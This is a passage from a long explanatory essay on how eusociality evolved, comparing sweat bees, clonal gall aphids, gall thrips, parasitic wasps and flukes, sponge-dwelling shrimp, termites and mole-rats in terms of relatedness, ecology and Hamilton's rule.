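Some species are less flexible. *Limited social plasticity in the socially polymorphic sweat bee Lasioglossum calceatum* reports that when researchers moved bees from a solitary northern population to a southern site where the local bees are social, most continued to nest alone. The populations of this species probably differ genetically. In *L. baleicum*, social and solitary nests can occur at the same site. *Developmental transcriptomes predict adult social behaviours in the socially flexible sweat bee* notes that the social nests are mainly in sunny patches and the solitary ones in the shade, where the ground is cooler.

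The transplants are strong evidence that a change in season length can start or stop helping, but season length explains only part of a daughter's decision. In a short summer her mother has no second brood, so a daughter who stayed would have nothing to help raise, and b would be zero. In a longer summer the mother has a second brood, but the daughter also has time to raise one of her own. Some other factor, such as ants that empty the nests of lone females, must make helping the better choice.

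### A chemical sign of the queen's fertility

Daughters of the tropical sweat bee *Megalopta genalis* may stay as workers, take over the nest or leave to found their own. A daughter would choose best if she knew how many eggs her mother was going to lay, and in 2026 Callum Kingwell, William Wcislo and colleagues discovered that the species has a signal of this. Smithsonian magazine's *Does Helping Your Mom Pay Off?* (2026) describes how the researchers followed marked bees in about 450 artificial nests on Barro Colorado Island in Panama and repeatedly sampled the chemicals on the bodies of live females.

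The signal is a group of waxy compounds called methylalkanes. Queens with more of them later laid more eggs, their workers gained more through the extra siblings, and more of their daughters stayed. Exposure to the compounds held back the development of females' reproductive organs and made them submissive even when no queen was present. Smithsonian magazine's *In This Bee Species, Why Do Some Daughters Leave Home* reports Kingwell's explanation that a poor egg-layer cannot easily fake the signal because making the compounds requires a dietary protein she also needs for her eggs.

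The study suggests that daughters respond to differences in b between nests of the same species, but it does not show that those who stay do better than they would have by leaving. In *Kinship, parental manipulation and evolutionary origins of eusociality* (2015), Kapheim, Nonacs and colleagues found that workers of the same species passed on fewer genes than females who founded their own nests, and concluded that mothers manipulate daughters into helping. A compound that suppresses a daughter's reproduction also fits that conclusion.

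The two findings are compatible if mothers make some daughters less able to reproduce alone, for example by underfeeding them, and those daughters use the pheromone to judge whether staying is worthwhile. An underfed worker would then give up less by staying than the average founder's success suggests. To test this, researchers would have to compare daughters that stayed with daughters of the same size that left, at different pheromone levels.

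### Whether dividing the work is a benefit in itself

A group may have advantages besides guarding and a long season. If one female lays and another forages, each might become better at her task, which would further increase b. Field lists several possible reasons, including that a full-time forager learns where the food and the nest are, and that neither female has to go through the hormonal changes involved in repeatedly switching between producing eggs and foraging.

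Dividing up the tasks does not by itself increase the number of young, however. In Field's digger wasp, a specialist who could move all her resources to one task would either lay three times as many eggs as a lone female or feed 1.5 times as many larvae. One egg-layer and two foragers would therefore raise exactly as many young as three lone females. The group raises more only if specialists are more efficient than generalists or if the group has some other advantage, such as better defence. It raises fewer if specialists cannot move all their resources to one task.

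The first helpers may also have wasted effort because mothers did not adjust to them. When researchers removed food from the nests of a solitary mud-dauber wasp, the mothers did not replace it, which suggests that they provide a fixed ration without checking what is in the nest. In a digger wasp of the genus *Ammophila*, two females sometimes feed the same larva after one has replaced the other's egg. Each brings as much food as a lone mother would, and together they produce one heavier offspring instead of two ordinary ones. A mother who likewise kept bringing a full ration when she had her first helper would have gained little. Some mothers do adjust, however, and *Ammophila* females partly replaced food that researchers removed.

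In some experiments, solitary bees divided the work as soon as researchers made them share a nest. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson took this as a sign that early helpers needed few new abilities. Field also cautions that selection may already have shaped how these bees behave with nestmates, because the sweat bees tested descend from social ancestors and the carpenter bees sometimes share nests in nature.

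Winder and Field (2026), in *Plasticity and subfertility at the evolution of eusociality*, studied *Ammophila pubescens*, a wasp that cares for its young but has no helpers. They manipulated how much food females brought to their nests, producing a range from egg-laying specialists to foraging specialists. They asked whether an egg-layer could produce enough extra eggs to replace the offspring her helper gives up, whether a forager could feed the extra larvae, and whether small females would gain by helping larger ones. The experiment is complete, but the abstract of the preprint, posted in September 2026, does not report the results.

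### What varies within a species

In all these bees, whether females live alone or socially depends mainly on b and c. The length of the summer determines whether there is a brood to help with. Predators and rivals determine how a lone female fares, and in *M. genalis* the mother's fertility affects how much a daughter can add. Relatedness varies much less. In *L. baleicum* most mothers mate once, so a daughter who stays and a daughter who leaves are usually equally related to their mother's young.

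Relatedness may have mattered more when helping first evolved, since a comparison in which r hardly varies cannot reveal its effect. Relatedness does differ between the workers and the intruders in shared nests, and the intruders lay eggs while the workers do not.

A flexible species also inherits abilities that the first social bees had to evolve. Solitary *H. rubicundus* in the north descend from social ancestors, so moving a female south reveals an old ability to produce helpers. The length of the season may trigger that ability today without having caused it to evolve. *Megalopta* is probably closer to the beginning of social life, as biologists think its social behavior is among the most recently evolved in bees, wasps and ants. But even *Megalopta* queens already produce a signal that their daughters respond to.

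## Clonal aphids, gall thrips and the defence of a home that holds the food

Aphids are evidence that close kinship is not enough to produce eusociality. These small sap-sucking insects reproduce without sex for most of the year, so a mother, her daughters and her granddaughters can all be genetically identical (r = 1). Yet in *Patrolling and Cleaning*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) count only about 80 social species among more than 5,100, or 1.6%.

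Social aphid species have soldiers, young aphids that attack predators. Most stab them with the needle-like mouthparts that other aphids use only for feeding. The entomologist Shigeyuki Aoki described the first sterile soldiers in 1977. These soldiers never moult to the next stage, so they never reproduce, but soldiers of some other species can grow up and breed if they survive. Stern and Foster (1996), in *The evolution of soldiers in aphids*, avoid calling these species eusocial because the usual definitions do not account for clones. Species with sterile soldiers still fit the broad definition, since generations overlap and soldiers protect young that are not their own.

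Clones have less of an advantage under Hamilton's rule than r = 1 suggests. An aphid is as closely related to her clone-mates' offspring as to her own, so selection favours helping when b exceeds c. The threshold is the same for a daughter whose mother mated once. Clonality removes the genetic conflict over who reproduces, but clones still need an ecological reason to help.

### Soldiers and galls

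Most aphid species with soldiers live in galls for at least part of their life cycle. In spring a foundress hatches on a tree and makes the plant grow a hollow chamber around her. She and her descendants feed on the sap in its walls, and later generations grow wings and leave, usually for a different kind of plant. *Plant Manipulation by Gall-Forming Social Aphids for Waste Management* estimates that no more than 10% of aphid species, or about 500, make conspicuous galls. If so, at least one in six of these species has soldiers. A few species with soldiers now spend the whole year in the open, but their ancestors probably made galls too.

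Soldiers may be more common than these numbers suggest, because few biologists have looked for them. *Ecological correlates of sociality in Pemphigus aphids* (Pike, Whitfield and Foster, 2007) reports that only nine of the 65 species of *Pemphigus* had been searched for soldiers, and that eight of the nine had them. One of the eight was *Pemphigus bursarius*, which Stern and Foster had thought lacked soldiers. Researchers may have searched the most promising species first, but 80 is still best read as a minimum.

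The link between galls and soldiers is also weaker evidence than it looks. All known aphid soldiers belong to two closely related subfamilies, in which gall-making probably began more than 65 million years ago. Pike and colleagues cite an estimate that soldiers evolved at least 17 separate times within this branch, so something about the branch favours them. But its members inherited other traits along with gall-making, and counting each origin as independent evidence for galls would repeat the mistake that made the case for haplodiploidy look stronger than it was. Comparing gall-makers with one another is a better test.

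### How a fortress pays

In 1998 Queller and Strassmann gave the name "fortress defence" to the advantage of staying in a safe home that holds food. Strassmann and Queller later illustrated it with a young female who can leave home or stay with her mother. Suppose she would survive the move with probability s, and that a female at either site can raise n young. If she leaves, she can expect sn offspring. If she stays and doubles her mother's output, she adds n siblings. The ratio of benefit to cost is therefore

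b/c = n/(sn) = 1/s

Where siblings and offspring are equally valuable, staying is better whenever moving is at all risky. If half of all females die on the way, b/c is 2, which favours staying however many males the mother has mated with. The calculation assumes that the home has enough spare food and room for a second brood. In a gall the young also feed themselves, so a colony needs few foragers, and the first specialised helpers are usually soldiers.

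Bernard Crespi proposed in 1994 that three conditions are together enough to produce eusociality in animals that live in groups, though it might also arise without them:

1. Food and shelter are in the same place.
2. Intruders put the group under strong pressure to defend itself.
3. The animals have the means to fight.

One of his reasons was that an enclosed home keeps relatives together. The gall could therefore raise both r and b, which makes it harder to tell which one explains the soldiers.

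Aphids in galls can meet all three conditions. Whether they meet the second depends partly on how they deal with waste. Aphids excrete sugary honeydew, which could drown a colony in a sealed chamber. Many species coat the droplets with wax and push them out through a hole, but predators can enter through it. In *Pemphigus spyrothecae* the soldiers do this cleaning, and Benton and Foster showed experimentally in 1992 that the work puts them at a disadvantage and that colonies need it to survive. Cleaning may have come before defence, since some gall aphids clean without any known soldiers. Small aphids working at the entrance would have been the first to meet a predator.

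Aphids also had weapons before they evolved soldiers. In both subfamilies, newly hatched foundresses fight over places to make a gall. Those of *Epipemphigus niisimae* often fight to the death, and those of *Pemphigus betae* can shove and kick each other for up to two days. To evolve soldiers, a clone may have needed only to produce similar fighters in later generations.

Stern and Foster argue that the question for a clone is how many soldiers to produce, rather than whether a daughter should leave home. Soldiers slow the colony's growth and reduce the number of winged migrants, so they are worthwhile only if they prevent greater losses than they cause.

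Some aphid soldiers defend colonies that live in the open rather than in galls. Liu and colleagues watched *Ceratovacuna lanigera*, which lives on the undersides of grass leaves. Of 200 soldiers, 67% were patrolling and 20.5% were clearing honeydew. Soldiers that found the eggshells of predatory hoverflies attacked them with the horns on their heads. Stern and Foster think that horned soldiers evolved separately from the soldiers in galls, because they are a different juvenile stage and use a different weapon. If so, soldiers can evolve without a gall. Liu and colleagues suspect instead that the behaviour is left over from a gall-making ancestor, and cite a recent study in partial support. Neither possibility contradicts Crespi, who did not claim that his conditions were necessary.

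### Three aphids on the same kind of tree

Pike and colleagues compared three *Pemphigus* species that make galls on black poplars. They opened galls through the season to count the aphids, and tied nylon stockings over others to catch the migrants.

| | *P. populi* | *P. bursarius* | *P. spyrothecae* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | None | Ordinary-looking young that attack | Aggressive young with enlarged legs |
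| Time in the gall | About 2 months | About 3 months | 5–6 months |
| Gall | Sealed until the aphids leave | Small hole for most of the season | Small hole from about August |
| Aphids per gall at the peak | 43 | 58 | 223 |
| Period over which migrants leave | 1–2 days | 30–40 days | About 60 days |
| Migrants per gall | 41 | 59 | 129 |

All three species are clonal inside the gall, so differences in relatedness cannot explain why only two have soldiers. The species with the most specialised soldiers stays longest in a gall that predators can enter. *P. populi*, which has no soldiers, keeps its gall sealed and then leaves all at once. Its enemies are no less common. On the day after the migrants left, 131 of 150 galls contained predators, other aphids or harmful fungi.

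The comparison links soldiers to long exposure to predators, but a long stay in the gall may have favoured soldiers, or soldiers may have made a long stay possible. *P. spyrothecae* also spends its whole life cycle on poplar, whereas the other two species move to a second host, and Pike and colleagues think that losing the second host probably lengthened its time in the gall. The comparison cannot separate these effects because the three species differ in many ways and were sampled in different years and partly in different countries.

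Lawson and Abbot (2011) reported a similar contrast between two other poplar aphids. Soldiers of *Pemphigus obesinymphae* killed insects much larger than themselves, while the closely related *Pemphigus populicaulis* showed no comparable defence.

### When clones mix

Aphids can walk into another clone's gall, so a colony that began as one clone may become mixed. Stern and Foster thought this might explain why altruism is rare among aphids, since soldiers in a mixed colony would waste part of their effort on aphids from other clones. They saw the gall as a barrier that keeps the clone together, but measurements of mixing suggest that it does not always work well.

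| Species | Mixing inside galls | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| *Melaphis rhois* | Two genotypes in 1 of 690 galls | None known |
| *Ceratovacuna nekoashi* | None in 5 galls | Yes |
| *P. populicaulis* and *P. populitransversus* | Up to 25% of aphids differed from the foundress | No comparable defence in the first, unknown in the second |
| *P. obesinymphae* | 41% unrelated to the foundress, on average, in 7 galls | Yes |

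Soldiers occur both in the species with no detected clonal mixing and in the species with the most, while *M. rhois* has almost no mixing and no known soldiers. The methods differed, and the older ones could miss aphids from other clones that happened to share the foundress's markers, but there is no sign that clonal purity alone determines which species evolve soldiers.

Relatedness does matter within a gall. Patrick Abbot and two colleagues, who made the *P. obesinymphae* measurements in 2001, found that aphids in another clone's gall defended it less and put more into their own reproduction. Residents and intruders had the same walls, food and predators, but intruders had fewer clone-mates to protect.

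A simple calculation shows why this should make a difference. Suppose a soldier's defence saves b aphids at random and costs her clone c. If a fraction f of the aphids in the gall are her clone-mates, and the others are unrelated, defence is worthwhile only if

fb > c

This is Hamilton's rule with r equal to f. At the average level of mixing, residents make up 59% of the gall, so selection favours defence by residents if b/c exceeds 1/0.59, or 1.7. Intruders make up the other 41%, so for them b/c would have to exceed 2.4 even if they all came from one clone, and more if they came from several. Between these limits, selection favours defence by residents but not by intruders. Seven galls is a small sample, and aphids that migrate may differ in other ways from those that stay. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that kinship affects helping when residents and intruders share the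 same ecology.

Aphids do not always treat clone-mates differently from non-relatives. In *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids*, Uematsu, Yang and Foster (2025) studied aphids that butt each other over feeding sites on open bamboo leaves. Kinship did not affect how long a contest lasted or which aphid won. The contests took little time and caused few injuries, so an aphid had little to gain by sparing a relative.

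The same study weakens the idea that galls matter mainly because they keep clones pure. The average relatedness between opponents was 0.79, and 56% of the contests were between clone-mates. The other pairs must often have been relatives too, because the average would have been only about 0.56 if they had all been unrelated. An open leaf can therefore hold close kin, while an aphid in a *P. obesinymphae* gall may have many unrelated neighbours. These are different species, but the comparison suggests that a gall's value as a home to defend may be at least as important as its effect on relatedness.

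### Soldiers in Australian thrips

Thrips are tiny, slender insects with haplodiploid sex determination, so relatedness in their colonies depends on mating. *Social biology and sex ratios of the eusocial gall-inducing thrips Kladothrips hamiltoni*, by Kranz, Schwarz and colleagues, describes the species as one of six Australian gall thrips that biologists have identified as eusocial. A single foundress starts the gall, raises her brood in it and stays inside for life. Some of her offspring become soldiers and others disperse.

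The thrips also meet Crespi's conditions. Their galls, on acacias, provide both food and shelter. According to *Delayed colonisation of Acacia by thrips and the timing of host-conservatism*, other thrips invade the galls and kill the gall-makers. These invaders are about the same size as the defenders, so a soldier can fight them.

Relatedness in these colonies is high but varies. Chapman and Crespi (1998), in *High relatedness and inbreeding in two species of haplodiploid eusocial thrips*, estimated it at 0.5 to 0.85 in *Oncothrips tepperi* and about 0.5 in *Oncothrips habrus*, where some mothers apparently mate with more than one male. Both species had an inbreeding coefficient of 0.38, the highest then known for eusocial insects, on a scale from 0 for random mating to 1 for complete inbreeding. Chapman, Crespi and colleagues, in *High relatedness and inbreeding at the origin of eusociality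 in gall-inducing thrips*, used genetic data on five species and an evolutionary tree to estimate that relatedness was 0.64 to 0.92 and the inbreeding coefficient 0.33 to 0.64 when soldiers first evolved.

The gall may partly explain both numbers, because brothers and sisters mature in the same chamber and may have few other mates. Inbreeding makes siblings more closely related, but it does not necessarily favour helping them, because if a female who left also mated with a relative, her own offspring would be more closely related to her too.

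Like the mating records of ants, bees and wasps, the reconstruction used only eusocial species. It supports high relatedness at the origin of soldiers but cannot show whether relatedness was lower in gall thrips that never evolved them. The same genus includes such species. In *Primordial Enemies*, a study of fungal disease in thrips, galls of *Kladothrips intermedius*, which has soldiers, held an average of 155 insects. Galls of two species without soldiers, in which a mother lives with her offspring, averaged 141 and 313. A large family in a gall is therefore not enough for soldiers to evolve. Time may again be the missing factor, since Whyte (2021), in *The weird eusociality of polyembryonic parasites*, notes that soldiers in both aphids and thrips are associated with host plants that prolong the formation of galls.

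### Clones inside a living host

Whyte mainly discusses parasites that multiply inside another animal. The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* lays an egg in a host insect, and the egg divides into many embryos. Most become ordinary larvae and later adult wasps. Some develop early into soldiers that attack competitors in the same host. These soldiers never receive the cells that would produce sperm or eggs, so they are sterile.

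Certain flukes, which are parasitic flatworms, also form clonal colonies inside snails. A fluke egg develops into a single larva, which produces more larvae without sex, and these produce further generations. Some of the offspring are soldiers, and others eventually leave for the next host. Biologists have not yet ruled out that the soldiers can reproduce.

Under a strict reading of the broad definition, the flukes are eusocial and the wasps are not, because only the flukes have overlapping generations. Whyte considers this distinction confusing and would call both eusocial, since both have soldier castes that evolved under similar conditions.

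Clonality probably leads to soldiers in these parasites because the host, like an aphid's gall, is both food and shelter, and rival parasites compete for it. The host's body wall also keeps the clone together better than an open leaf would. Stern and Foster describe experiments with related wasps in which larvae recognised and attacked a second clone placed in the same host until only one was left.

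Relatedness within a clone of parasitic flukes stays at 1 while the danger varies, so flukes could also show how much ecology matters. Whyte cites a 2020 study by Resetarits, Torchin and Hechinger that found more soldiers in fluke colonies where the threat of invasion is greater. Another study he cites found soldiers in four of the five fluke species it examined. Whyte expects soldiers to be most useful in hosts that often carry several parasites, but the evidence linking soldiers to particular kinds of host is still much better for aphids and thrips.

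### The argument from rarity

In 2010, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson used the rarity of eusociality in clones as evidence against kin selection. They wrote that vast numbers of species are clonal or haplodiploid, and that clones have the highest possible relatedness, yet only one major group, the gall-making aphids, had become eusocial. This last claim can apply only to clones, because ants, bees and wasps are haplodiploid and include many eusocial species.

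Supporters of kin selection answer that relatedness was never supposed to be enough, as Boomsma also says of lifetime monogamy. They are right, because even at r = 1 a clone gains nothing from soldiers that save fewer aphids than it loses by producing them. But relatedness then cannot explain why some clonal species have soldiers and thousands of others do not. Ecology is the right place to look for that explanation, as the 2010 paper argued. The paper's conclusion that relatedness is unimportant does not follow, because the rarity of soldiers among close relatives is not evidence about what happens among strangers. The behaviour of intruders in *P. obesinymphae* galls is better evidence on that point, and it favours kin selection.

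The number of clonal societies also depends on how biologists define a society. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson wrote that no parasitoid wasp was eusocial, although biologists had known since 1981 that some polyembryonic ones have sterile soldiers. A definition that requires overlapping generations would exclude these wasps, even though their soldiers give up reproduction. Stern and Foster mention a sea anemone, *Anthopleura elegantissima*, whose clones have sterile warriors that fight neighbouring clones.

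In other clones, such as siphonophores and bryozoans, the members are physically joined and may specialise in feeding, defence or reproduction. Biologists often treat such a colony as one animal, just as they treat the cells of a body as parts of one individual. Lists of eusocial species therefore tend to omit the clones that cooperate most closely, which makes clonal altruism look rarer than it is.

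A fairer test would include only clonal animals whose members can move separately and whose home is worth defending. It would compare species with and without soldiers, measuring how long each home lasts, how often enemies get in and how much the clones mix. Gall-making aphids are the most promising group, provided that researchers also publish searches that find no soldiers, as Stern and Foster urged in 1996.

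## Sponge shrimp, termites and mole-rats

Sponge-dwelling shrimp, termites and mole-rats live in enclosed homes with food inside or close by, much as gall aphids do. But they reproduce sexually, and both sexes have two sets of chromosomes, so neither cloning nor haplodiploidy can explain why some of them are eusocial. Each group has close relatives that live in similar places but have no workers.

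### A shrimp colony in a sponge

Duffy (1996), in *Eusociality in a coral-reef shrimp*, reported the first eusocial animal known from the sea, *Synalpheus regalis*. This shrimp lives in the canals of sponges on the reefs of Belize. A colony may have more than 300 members but only one breeding female. In the laboratory, the larger members, most of which apparently never breed, defended the colony against shrimp of other species. Their main weapon is an enlarged claw that snaps shut and shoots out a jet of water.

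The sponge is a good example of a fortress. *The ecology and evolution of eusociality in sponge-dwelling shrimp* (Duffy 2002) describes it as both home and food, since the shrimp seem to eat its tissue or secretions. Few predators fit into the canals. The most likely enemies are other shrimp that want the space. The highly social species occupy nearly every suitable sponge.

Relatedness among the larger non-breeding members of *S. regalis* colonies averaged 0.50, as expected for full siblings. In one colony, 19 of the 20 shrimp tested each carried the same two versions of one gene. This happens when the mother has two copies of one version and the father has two copies of the other. Inbreeding would have made it rarer for a shrimp to carry two different versions, so these colonies are ordinary families with one mother and one father.

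### Young that crawl and young that drift

In some sponge-dwelling species of *Synalpheus*, the eggs hatch into larvae that drift away in the plankton. In others, they hatch into crawling young that usually stay in their mother's sponge at first. The sponge gives both groups much the same fortress, but only crawling young grow up among close relatives. Eusociality has evolved only in species with crawling young, which suggests that a fortress alone is not enough.

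In 2010 Duffy and Kenneth Macdonald compared 20 species from Belize and found that eusociality had arisen only where the young do not disperse. Later discoveries fit this pattern. In *Eusociality unveiled*, Ashrafi and Hultgren described two eusocial species from Madagascar and noted that all eusocial species whose larvae are known have crawling young. *Synalpheus idelisae*, which Hultgren, Camia and Bailey (2026) described from Puerto Rico and the Dominican Republic in *A new eusocial species of snapping shrimp, Synalpheus idelisae n. sp*, also has crawling young. Ashrafi and Hultgren identified seven eusocial lineages in the genus, so the pattern does not depend on a single ancestor, although some of the lineages belong to groups of similar species whose classification is not yet settled.

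Some sponge-dwelling shrimp live in large groups without workers. Solomon Chak and colleagues used breeding and colony-size records to sort more than 30 species into three types: pairs, communal groups in which many females breed, and eusocial colonies. Chak recalls in *Evolutionary transitions towards eusociality in snapping shrimps* that the records came from more than 60,000 specimens. The evolutionary tree suggested that communal and eusocial species evolved separately from pair-living ancestors. *Independent Evolutionary Origins of Complex Sociality in Marine Life* (Guenzel 2017) quotes Chak as saying that communal species, in which unrelated shrimp live together, have never become eusocial.

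This is evidence against the idea that a defensible nest is enough to produce workers in any group that shares it. Communal shrimp live in groups in such nests, but many of them breed. Chak concluded that the results affirm the importance of kin selection.

However, staying at home changes more than relatedness. A larva that drifts away can neither defend its mother's sponge nor benefit from its defence. Young that stay add defenders, overlap with their parents' later broods and may inherit the sponge. Crawling therefore raises both r and b and may lower c, and the comparison cannot show which effect mattered most. A better test would be a species whose crawling young grow up among the young of other mothers.

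*Synalpheus chacei* comes closer to this than *S. regalis* does, because its colonies often change queens. The table uses Duffy's figures from Belize.

| | *S. regalis* | *S. chacei* |
|---|---|---|
| Median colony size | 135.5 | 23 |
| Largest colony | about 350 | 238 |
| Breeding females | Never more than one | Usually one, none in 22% of colonies, 16 in the largest |
| Family structure | Mostly full siblings | In three of four colonies, the queen was not the mother of most of the young tested |

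Duffy predicted more aggression and weaker cooperation in *S. chacei*, because relatedness is lower and each member has a better chance of becoming a breeder. He had not yet tested this prediction, and the evidence for frequent changes of queen came from only 46 shrimp. Even if it is right, the two causes would be hard to separate, since a new queen lowers relatedness and also shows that helpers can become breeders.

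### Why most crawling species have no workers

Crawling young are not enough to produce eusociality. In Belize and Panama, *Synalpheus paraneptunus* usually lives as one pair per sponge, often with a few young. A closely related form in Florida lives in groups of 2 to 23, usually with a single breeding female. Both have crawling young. The closest relatives of *S. chacei* apparently have them too, but as far as Duffy knew, these species lived only in pairs.

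Eusocial shrimp may differ from other shrimp in the range of sponges they can use. Duffy and Macdonald found that eusocial species in Belize were more abundant and lived in more kinds of sponge than their non-social relatives. Eusociality could have caused this, if large colonies can seize sponges that pairs cannot. Brooks, Maia and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological generalism facilitates the evolution of sociality in snapping shrimps*, tested which came first in 38 species. They found that eusociality had evolved almost exclusively from ancestors that already used several hosts. Sponge size mattered more for communal breeding. Ecology thus helps to explain which shrimp became eusocial, although it is less clear why using more kinds of sponge should make helping beneficial.

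It is also unclear why only one female breeds. Duffy saw no sign that the queen of *S. regalis* bullies the others. In some related species, the queen even sheds her snapping claw and grows a second small one. Hultgren and colleagues found the same in *S. idelisae*. A queen without her main weapon is unlikely to hold her position by force.

Duffy suggested that the other shrimp may be avoiding incest. If everyone in the sponge is a sibling or parent and every other sponge is full, a young shrimp has no suitable mate at home and nowhere to go. It loses little by defending its parents' brood, so c is low. Family life can therefore favour helping both by raising r and by removing potential mates. Helpers may also keep the ability to breed. *Social Control of Reproduction and Breeding Monopolization in the Eusocial Snapping Shrimp* (Chak, Rubenstein and Duffy, 2015) found that a female worker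 of *Synalpheus elizabethae* can mature when the queen is absent.

### Termites that live in their food

Termites resemble these shrimp. They usually live in families founded by one pair, and many spend their lives inside the wood they eat. In these wood-dwelling species, most colony members can still become breeders. Biologists often call them workers, but "pseudergates", or false workers, is more exact. The soldiers, which have large heads and jaws for defence, are almost always sterile.

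Termites that leave the nest to forage are more likely to have true workers, which have little or no chance of breeding. In *A new narrative for social immunity research in termites*, Goes, Cole and colleagues (2026) divide termites into three types. In the type they consider ancestral, which includes drywood and dampwood termites, young can stay as they are, moult back towards an earlier form or develop into breeders. In the second, development splits early into a line that can grow wings and a worker line that cannot, though a worker occasionally becomes a wingless breeder. In the third, the worker line cannot breed at all. Several lineages evolved specialised workers independently.

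The false workers of the drywood termite *Cryptotermes secundus* do not help raise their siblings. *Workers of a drywood termite do not work* describes an experiment on 24 colonies collected from dead mangrove trees in northern Australia. The researcher added about 20% more eggs and small young to some of the colonies. If the older young stay at home to raise siblings, extra brood should give them more reason to stay, but the older young did not behave as helpers. The paper concludes that termites first stayed at home for their own benefit and that altruistic helping evolved later, in soldiers and true workers.

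The difference makes sense under Hamilton's rule. Inside a log, food surrounds the young and a sibling can add little to it, so b is small for every kind of help except defence. A termite that forages outside brings back food that its nestmates could not otherwise reach, so b is larger. A foraging colony's nest can also outlast any one piece of food, whereas a termite in a shrinking log benefits from keeping the option to grow wings and leave. Relatedness explains little of the difference, because both kinds of colony usually begin with a single pair.

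The order of events is harder to establish. Foraging may have favoured permanent workers, or permanent workers may have made it possible to forage far from the nest. True workers evolved more than once, so comparing termite lineages should help test which came first, but Goes and colleagues point out that biologists still know too little about the castes of many of these lineages.

The closest living relatives of termites are wood roaches of the genus *Cryptocercus*. They also live in rotting wood, in families with both parents, but have neither soldiers nor workers. Living in rotting wood with close family is therefore not enough for eusociality to evolve. But all termites descend from one eusocial ancestor, so this comparison counts as only one case.

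### When unrelated colonies merge

The dampwood termite *Zootermopsis nevadensis* mates in large flights, after which many pairs settle in the same fallen tree. *Diversity of Termite Breeding Systems* reports that when their tunnels meet, a king or queen often dies and the survivors merge into one colony. Such mergers are common in some termites, and mixed families can also form when several pairs found a colony together. In the Australian termite *Mastotermes darwiniensis*, 5 of 19 colonies tested contained mixed families.

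In *Nonrelatives inherit colony resources in a primitive termite* (2009), Philip Johns and colleagues staged meetings between unrelated *Z. nevadensis* colonies. Members of both colonies cooperated after the merger. The new breeders developed from workers of one or both colonies, and sometimes bred with each other. A worker could therefore inherit a nest and a workforce that had partly belonged to an unrelated colony.

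Johns and colleagues thought that early termites lived in much the same way. If neighbours often killed kings and queens, a young termite that stayed at home had a good chance of breeding there soon, so its relatedness to the brood mattered less. Barbara Thorne and colleagues had suggested in 2003 that even soldiers may have first evolved to fight for the chance to replace the dead king or queen. Some living species have soldiers with working reproductive organs, which supports this idea, but such soldiers are rare.

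Defenders of kin selection can accept the experiment and still reject that conclusion. Like unrelated *Polistes* helpers, the workers that inherited were not sterile, so the mergers are not evidence that a permanently sterile caste could evolve among non-relatives. Both colonies had also begun as families and already had soldiers before they met.

Soldiers in a merged colony are more puzzling, because they defend everyone and will almost never inherit. Padget, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing the cost?*, modelled how many soldiers each family should produce. For a colony on its own, they write reproductive output as

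W = (1 − cI)(1 + bI)

Here I is the investment in soldiers, c is its cost in lost breeders, and b is the improvement in the breeders' success. (These are not quite the b and c of Hamilton's rule.) The best investment is

I = ½(1/c − 1/b)

In a merged colony, each family still bears the burden of its own soldiers but shares their protection with the other family. A soldier's benefit to her own family therefore depends on R, the family's share of the merged colony. The table gives the results for c = 1 and b = 10, assuming neither changes after the merger.

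| Situation | Best investment in soldiers | Reproductive output |
|---|---|---|
| Colony on its own | 45% | 3.0 |
| Merged, each family half the colony | 27% | 2.7 |
| Merged, family with 30% of the colony | 0% | 4.0 |
| Merged, family with 70% of the colony | 43% | 2.3 |

Two families of equal size both do worse than before, because each relies partly on the other's soldiers. If the families differ in size, the smaller one does better, because it can stop producing soldiers and rely on the larger one's. Lower relatedness therefore reduces investment in defence even though the home and the enemies are the same.

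In real colonies, however, the number of soldiers sometimes rises after a merger. Padget and colleagues suggest that soldiers may then take fewer resources to produce. With the values in the table and equal families, c would have to fall by more than a third to raise investment above its original level. The model also treats each family as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out competition among workers to become the next king or queen, which Johns and colleagues considered the main benefit.

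Other termite species can be surprisingly friendly to strangers. Cooney, Vitikainen and colleagues (2016) found in *Lack of aggression and apparent altruism towards intruders in a primitive termite* that workers of *Pterotermes occidentis* could tell intruders from nestmates but gave the intruders more cooperative attention. In *Zootermopsis angusticollis*, termites groomed members of other colonies and showed little aggression. *Us, them, and the others* suggests that the workers may gain a chance to breed if the colonies merge, or that the colonies, all from one region, may have been related and smelled alike. Only the first explanation would count against the importance of kinship, and the study did not measure how closely the original colonies were related.

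### Mole-rats with and without inbreeding

Mole-rats are African rodents that dig long burrows to reach roots and tubers. The naked mole-rat of East Africa and the Damaraland mole-rat of southern Africa are the usual examples of eusocial mammals. In both species, normally only one female in a colony breeds.

In 1990 Hudson Kern Reeve and colleagues used DNA fingerprinting to estimate an average relatedness of 0.81 within naked mole-rat colonies, well above the 0.5 of full siblings. They attributed this to generations of mating between close relatives. If a female's only alternative were to leave and breed with an unrelated male, her own pups would be related to her by 0.5. To pass on as many of her genes by staying, she would need to add only 0.5/0.81 = 0.62 pups to her mother's litters for each pup she gave up. Inbreeding thus seemed to favor helping in mole-rats by raising relatedness within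 the colony, as haplodiploidy had once seemed to in ants.

Damaraland mole-rats show that eusociality does not require such high relatedness. Their colonies consist mainly of an unrelated pair and their offspring, and in 2002 Tamsin Burland and colleagues estimated average relatedness at 0.46. By the same calculation, a helper must add 0.5/0.46 = 1.09 pups for each one she gives up, about the same as a daughter in any family with one father. Even naked mole-rats prefer unrelated mates when they can find them, according to two studies from 2000 that Duffy cites. Inbreeding may therefore be more a consequence of living in closed colonies than a cause of eusociality.

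Damaraland mole-rat helpers have little chance to breed at home. When Nigel Bennett and colleagues removed a breeder from a colony, the others did not try to breed until the researchers introduced an unrelated animal. In a later experiment, adding an unrelated adult started breeding activity even with the original breeders still there. These results support the incest explanation that Duffy proposed for shrimp.

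### Scattered food and dry soil

Jennifer Jarvis and colleagues argued in *Mammalian eusociality* (1994) that dry conditions made group life necessary. Tubers grow in scattered patches, and a mole-rat must dig blindly to find them. It can dig far only after rain has softened the soil. If each animal had a 20% chance of reaching a new patch before the ground hardened, ten digging independently would have an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A large enough patch can feed them all. The same conditions make it dangerous to leave the colony, so dry soil could both raise b and lower c.

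In 1997, Chris Faulkes and colleagues compared mole-rat species, taking shared ancestry into account, and found support for this hypothesis. But several mole-rat species that live in family groups inhabit wetter regions, so drought cannot be the only reason for staying at home. Drought may better explain large colonies than why young mole-rats first stayed.

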